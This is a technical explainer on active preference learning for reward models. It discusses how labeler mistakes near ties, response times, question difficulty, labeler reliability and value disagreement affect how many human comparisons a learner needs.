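In most experiments with language models, a reward model or an AI judge answers the learner's questions, or the learner looks up stored answers. Unlike these simulated labelers, people get tired and slow down on hard questions. They also contradict themselves and disagree with one another, whereas a simulated labeler applies one set of preferences. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues note in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2023) that annotators and researchers in three early RLHF projects disagreed on 23% to 37% of comparisons. People may also form a preference only when asked, so the order or wording of the questions can change the answer.

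*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) added a study with people because its simulated user follows fixed rules, whereas real decision-makers bring prior beliefs, change their approach and explore.

Simulators that sample answers from Bradley-Terry probabilities include some inconsistency but no mistakes beyond that noise, and simulators that always choose the option with the higher score include neither.

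### Extra mistakes near a tie

Active learners often ask about close calls, and people are most likely to make mistakes on such pairs. Suppose a labeler sometimes loses track of a subtle difference and gives the opposite of their real preference. For a pair with margin m, let the chance of such a reversal be

e = 0.3 × e^(−m),

which is 30% at an exact tie and 1.5% at a margin of 3. These rates are assumptions that illustrate the effect. If people prefer the better response with probability p, it now wins a share p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e of the answers. The table shows how many labels a majority vote needs to be right 95% of the time.

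| Margin | Real preference | Reversals | Observed preference | Labels without reversals | Labels with reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 25% | 52.5% | 270 | 1,050 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 20% | 56% | 65 | 185 |
| 1 | 73% | 11% | 68% | 10 | 18 |

The reversals nearly triple the number of labels needed for a 60–40 pair but less than double it for a pair with a margin of 1. Suppose an active learner mostly queries 60–40 pairs, while random pairs typically have a margin of 1. If the active learner needed a third as many labels as random choice without the reversals, it needs about half as many with them. If it needed two-thirds as many without them, it needs slightly more than random choice with them.

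A constant error rate would not reduce the saving. If labelers reversed 20% of their answers at every margin, the label count would grow 2.9-fold for the 60–40 pair and 3.3-fold for the other, which slightly favours the active learner. The effect on the saving depends on how steeply mistakes increase near ties. A developer can get some idea of this by having labelers judge a few pairs twice, far enough apart that they forget their first answers.

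### Close calls take longer

Psychologists often describe choices between two options with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of them. The stronger the preference, the faster the evidence accumulates, so close calls take longer. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes this model as well supported and uses response times to estimate the strength of a preference. In *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), a simple version of the model reduces exactly to Bradley-Terry if one ignores response times.

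In that version, the average decision time at margin m is

tanh(m/2) / (m/2)

times the decision time at a tie. This is 99% for a 60–40 pair, 60% for a margin of 3 and 25% for a margin of 8. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) adds a fixed time for taking in the question, which for two long responses can be most of the total.

Suppose a labeler takes 40 seconds to read a pair and another 20 to decide when the two responses are exactly tied. A 60–40 pair then takes about 60 seconds in total, and a pair with a margin of 3 takes about 52. If both pairs have the same feature difference, the information in an answer is proportional to p(1−p), which is 0.24 for the 60–40 pair and 0.045 for the other. The 60–40 pair therefore gives about 4.6 times as much information per second, and would still give more than three times as much if reading took no time.

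The extra time it takes to label close calls is therefore a weak objection by itself. Fatigue may be a bigger problem, because an active learner might give someone an hour of hard pairs, while random selection mixes in easy ones. The drift-diffusion calculation leaves this out, since it assumes the labeler is fresh for every question.

### Questions that people can answer

Robotics researchers ran into these problems early because a robot often has to learn from one person who will answer only a few dozen questions. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) examines volume removal, a popular rule that picks the question expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions. The paper proves that this rule gives its highest score to a pair of identical options. Every candidate predicts a 50% chance of either answer, so the rule counts half of the total probability as removed whatever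 the person says, even though the answer contains no information.

In practice, the search for the best question usually stops at some other pair, but that pair may be almost as hard to judge. For example, a person teaching a robot how fast to move might have to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

Bıyık and colleagues instead recommend information gain, which BALD also uses. They point out that it favours questions whose answers the robot cannot predict but the person can give confidently.

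An informative question can therefore be easy for a person to answer. In the earlier example with four pairs, BALD selects the trade-off pair, which looks close only because the learner's estimate of how much people value politeness is uncertain. There is a 46% chance that the pair's true margin is more than 1 in either direction, which would make it fairly easy for people.

Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about simulated driving and about a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 worked with a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each rule, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulated settings, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

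This is good evidence that one active rule suits people better than another, but the user study did not include random questions. In the paper's simulations, information gain led to slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions and far fewer than volume removal.

The learner can also account for the labeler's time by subtracting a penalty from each question's expected information gain and stopping when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. If the penalty were 0.1 bits for every question in the four-pair example, only the trade-off pair, with an expected gain of 0.18 bits, would be worth asking about.

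Later studies have also tried to make questions easier. In *CRED* (2026), 25 participants recruited on a university campus answered six questions per task about a robot's movements. They rated the questions from the paper's method as easier and less mentally demanding than the alternatives. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants answered ten questions per task about how a robot should carry a mug of coffee. In some conditions, an explanation first named the goal the robot was unsure about, such as staying away from a laptop.

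Both studies gave participants instructions about what the robot should achieve and compared the learned reward with a known one. This tests whether people can answer the questions correctly, but provides little evidence of how the method would handle people with different tastes. These tasks also involve a handful of features, compared with thousands for a language model.

### A simulation in which noise helped

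Park and Collins (2026) found in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (SFIHILO) that noise increased the relative advantage of active selection. Their method is meant for assistive devices such as exoskeletons. A user tries a control setting and says whether it was better or worse than the previous one. The learner must learn both how the settings affect physical outcomes, such as the energy used in walking, and how much the user cares about each outcome.

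Their selection rule, Boundary Lookahead, considers the possible results of trying each new setting. It picks the setting expected to leave the least uncertainty about a whole group of other settings that might be slightly better or worse than the current one. With 30 simulated users and eight outcomes, the average learning curves reached a 10% error rate in predicting preferences after

- 958 queries with random selection,
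- 563 with information gain, and
- 413 with Boundary Lookahead.

At two minutes per query, even the best method needs almost 14 hours from each user. It reached the same error rate after about 50 queries when it used only moderately easy comparisons.

The simulated users made most of their mistakes near ties. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, they reversed 24% of comparisons at a margin of 0.02, 7.9% at 0.04 and 0.23% at 0.08. More noise increased the number of queries for every method, especially random selection.

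This differs from the earlier calculation because the learner accounts for these mistakes. It estimates how noisy the answers are, and its formula for human error closely resembles the one that generates the simulated answers. It can therefore avoid questions whose answers would be mostly noise, while random selection keeps asking them. Active selection loses this advantage if people make mistakes that the learner's formula does not predict.

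Information gain saved queries when there were few outcomes to learn about, but it needed more queries than random selection at the highest number of outcomes tested. Park and Collins suggest that with many outcomes, the plausible reward functions differ most in regions with little data. Queries that resolve those differences may reveal little about the comparisons that matter. Boundary Lookahead kept its advantage because it scores a query by what it reveals about other settings. The same problem could affect information-gain rules for language models, although their pre-trained features make the comparison inexact.

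Leaving out an outcome the user cared about sharply increased errors, while adding irrelevant outcomes increased them only slightly. Park and Collins have not yet tested the system on people, so the evidence for its savings depends on how realistic the simulated users are.

### Choosing whom to ask

Labelers differ in care and expertise, so a learner can also choose whom to ask. A common model gives each labeler a reliability b, so that the better response in a pair with margin m wins with probability σ(b × m). A labeler with b = 0 guesses, and one with a very large b almost always picks the better response.

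Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let b vary by topic as well, since a lawyer may judge legal answers well and music recommendations badly. The information matrix becomes

I = Σ b² p(1−p) zzᵀ, with p = σ(b × θᵀz).

At each step, the learner picks the combination of pair and labeler that most increases the determinant of this matrix. The next table shows the increase for two of the four example pairs.

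| Pair | Careless labeler, b = 0.5 | Typical labeler, b = 1 | Careful labeler, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off pair (margin 0.5) | 10% | 37% | 124% |
| Politeness pair (margin 4) | 5.9% | 4.0% | 0.3% |

The careful labeler is by far the most informative about the trade-off pair, but the careless one is the most informative about the politeness pair. For any pair, the factor b²p(1−p) is largest when b × m is about 2.4, which means the labeler picks the better response 92% of the time.

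*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) explains why mistakes can be useful. How often a less reliable labeler picks the worse of two responses shows how much better the other one is. A perfectly reliable labeler always picks the better response, so their answers show only which one is better, not by how much.

This helps only if the learner needs to know the size of the margin and has a good estimate of b. If it assumes b = 1 for a labeler whose true value is 0.5, it will estimate a true margin of 4 as 2. A learner that only needs to know which response is better should still ask the careful labeler.

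#### Results with human ratings

Liu and colleagues tested their method on PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated answers from several language models. They turned the ratings into 42,306 comparisons, then divided the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. Each method used 5,000 labels to train a linear reward model on features from Gemma-7B. Each reward model then picked the best of two to four responses to each question, and the table shows the average human rating of its picks.

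| What the learner selects | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs and labelers | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Labelers only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Pairs only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Pairs only, with Active Preference Optimization | 66.2 | 66.1 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing pairs and labelers together did best, but it beat random choice by only 1.0 and 0.5 points. Choosing pairs but assigning labelers at random did worse than random choice. Other methods that treat all labelers as interchangeable may have the same problem, though this result comes from only one dataset and one fixed set of features.

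The experiment also gives the method help that a real project would have to pay for. The learner needs about 300 reliability estimates before it starts, and the budget of 5,000 labels excludes the data used to make them. People gave the final ratings, but the paper describes the training preferences as draws from its own probability model, so it is unclear whether the learner received people's recorded choices. PRISM records only one person's ratings of each conversation, so if the learner asked for another group's opinion of the same conversation, the answer would have to be simulated.

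#### When to ask, and whom

Freedman and colleagues' method also decides when a question is worth asking. At each step, the learner either acts on its current information and earns a reward, or asks a labeler and pays that labeler's fee. It plans several steps ahead, so it can weigh an expensive expert against a cheaper, less reliable labeler.

In one simulation, the learner recommended conferences to a student and could ask three professors which kinds of paper were most relevant. It earned more reward and estimated relevance more accurately when it could choose which professor to ask than when it was assigned one at random. With random assignment, it usually failed to identify the best conference.

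The three professors had reliabilities of 0, 0.01 and 50. Even on the easiest comparison in the paper's example, the professor with reliability 0.01 would be right only 52% of the time, so two of the three gave nearly worthless answers. Choosing among professional labelers who have all passed a screening test would probably help much less.

### One reward model for people who disagree

All these methods assume that labelers want the same thing and differ only in how reliably they recognise it. But some disagreements are about values. Suppose 60% of people prefer a concise answer by a reward margin of 2, while 40% prefer a detailed one by a margin of 4. The concise answer wins 53.6% of comparisons, so a single Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward 0.14 higher. Yet the average margin is 0.4 in favour of the detailed answer. The fitted reward understates how much the minority cares because people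 with a very strong preference choose their favourite only slightly more often than people with a strong one.

Response times could recover some of this information. Under the drift-diffusion model, people with a margin of 4 take about 63% as long to decide as people with a margin of 2. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) tested whether response times help estimate a group's average preference from anonymous choices, using 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The response times contained information about preferences that was missing from the choices alone. The experiment did not involve active selection, and reading time would make the signal harder to detect when responses are long.

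An active learner with a single reward model cannot distinguish a divided population from a near-tie. In the example, it would need about 530 labels to establish that the concise answer wins, and the result would still not show the disagreement.

Choosing labelers by estimated reliability can make this worse. Suppose every pair has a margin of 1 under the pooled reward, and a minority group agrees with the majority on three quarters of the pairs and holds the opposite view on the rest. Its members answer as consistently as anyone else but agree with the pooled reward only 62% of the time. The learner would estimate their reliability at 0.47 and give their answers about a quarter of the usual weight. If they disagreed with the majority on half the pairs, their estimated reliability would be zero, and the learner would stop asking them.

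This risk applies to any method that estimates a labeler's reliability by agreement with one shared reward, as Liu and colleagues do. A developer can reduce it by reserving a share of the queries for each group, or by measuring how consistent each labeler is with their own earlier answers. The developer must still decide how to combine conflicting values, which Freedman and colleagues describe as an open problem in social choice theory, the study of how groups make collective decisions.

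### Using the labels again

Human labels can remain useful after the model used to select them is replaced, depending partly on how they were selected. For example, Melikidze and colleagues improved a Tulu 3 policy with large-gap pairs selected using an ensemble attached to a separate reward model. Labels chosen with one model can therefore help another, at least when the selection rule favors pairs with a clear difference in quality, which are likely to benefit most models.

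Labels chosen to resolve one model's uncertainty may be less useful for training another. Suppose an active learner gets as much information about politeness from 10,000 comparisons as random selection would from 100,000. A later model also needs to learn about humour, and the responses differ in humour in the same proportion of comparisons in both datasets. The smaller dataset then has a tenth of the information about humour, and the standard error of the humour weight is about 3.2 times as large. Lin and colleagues also found, in a test with two versions of Gemma-2B, that the best dataset for one version was the worst for the other.

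A learned reward may be easier to reuse than the labels. Park and Collins used rewards learned from simulated users to search for the best control settings under 210 sets of restrictions, as if the device's hardware or safety limits had changed. The restrictions didn't change what the users wanted, so no new queries were necessary. Boundary Lookahead came closest to the best available settings, although it had done no better than information gain without the restrictions.
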